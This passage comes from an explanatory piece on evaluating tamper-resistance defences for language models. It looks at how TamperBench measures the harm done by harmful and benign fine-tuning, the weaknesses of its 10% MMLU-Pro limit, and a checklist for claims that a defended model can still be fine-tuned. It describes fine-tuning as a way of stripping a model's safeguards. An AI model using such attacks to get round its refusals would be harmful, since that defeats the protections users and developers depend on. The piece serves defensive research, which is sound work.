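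Two of the nine kinds are benign. In these, the model trains on 1,350 passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The researchers then measure its harmfulness with StrongREJECT and its general ability on 140 MMLU-Pro questions. They don't measure how well it learned to predict text from BookCorpus, so the benign runs show only whether harmless training weakens a safeguard or reduces general ability. Three of the four earlier defence papers that Hossain and colleagues surveyed have the same gap, because they didn't use a benchmark that involves fine-tuning.

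In every case, including the benign ones, the search also looks for the settings that produce the most harmful model whose MMLU-Pro score has dropped by no more than 10%. The benign run is therefore chosen for how much it weakened the safeguards, which may have little to do with how well the model learned. CRL, a defence that groups harmful prompts together in the model's internal representations, averaged 0.26 for harmfulness after benign training, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Its safeguard may be sturdier, or the model may have learned less from the books, and the published scores don't show which.

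The 10% limit is useful because it excludes models that have fallen apart. Without it, one of the harmful searches on Qwen3-8B chose a model whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%. But it has two weaknesses as a guide to benign performance:

- It compares each model with itself before tampering, so a model that the defence had already damaged can pass easily. TAR started at about 18%.
- A sample of 140 questions is small. For two models scoring around 45%, the formula from the previous section gives a smallest detectable gap of about 17 points.

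TamperBench also leaves out defences that remove knowledge, such as filtered pretraining data, because it tests only whether models keep refusing. Its experiments on larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, are preliminary and include no benign training. The toolkit accepts new evaluations, so a researcher could add a permitted task with plenty of room for improvement, score the model on it after training, and set the search to maximise that score. Giving the baseline the same 40 trials would then complete the benign half of a joint test.

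### A checklist for claims of preserved fine-tunability

Papers on defences often state that the model remains trainable on harmless tasks. These questions help to judge how well the evidence supports that.

1. Did the researchers fine-tune the defended model on a permitted task and score it on that task? General benchmarks before fine-tuning measure stability, and harmfulness after benign fine-tuning measures the safeguard.
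2. Did they fine-tune an undefended baseline on the same data, and do they say which version of the model it was? The original model and a safety-trained version can lead to opposite conclusions.
3. Do they give scores from before fine-tuning, and did the baseline improve by much? If it gained two points, the task can't reveal damage.
4. Did the baseline and the defended model get equally thorough searches for a learning rate? If there was only one rate, did it suit the baseline?
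5. Is there a learning curve or a count of steps to a target? Matching final scores can hide a model that learned at half the speed.
6. Is any permitted task close to the forbidden domain? Film reviews say little about whether a model defended against hazardous biology can still learn ordinary biology.
7. Do the resistance and fine-tunability results come from the same weights? Defences have settings that trade one for the other, so a paper could report a strongly defended version for resistance and a mild one for benign training.
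8. Did the defended model resist harmful training at the settings where it learned the permitted task? If the benign runs used a much gentler recipe, the paper hasn't shown that one model can do both.
9. How many seeds did they run, and how large a gap could the test have detected? "No significant difference" on 200 questions may be compatible with a loss of ten points.
10. Did anyone check general ability and read some answers after training? A model can pass a labelling task and no longer write a coherent paragraph.

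If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the claim is essentially untested. A paper that passes those but falls short on the next three has shown that the model can learn some task under some conditions, which may be enough for a developer whose task and recipe are similar.
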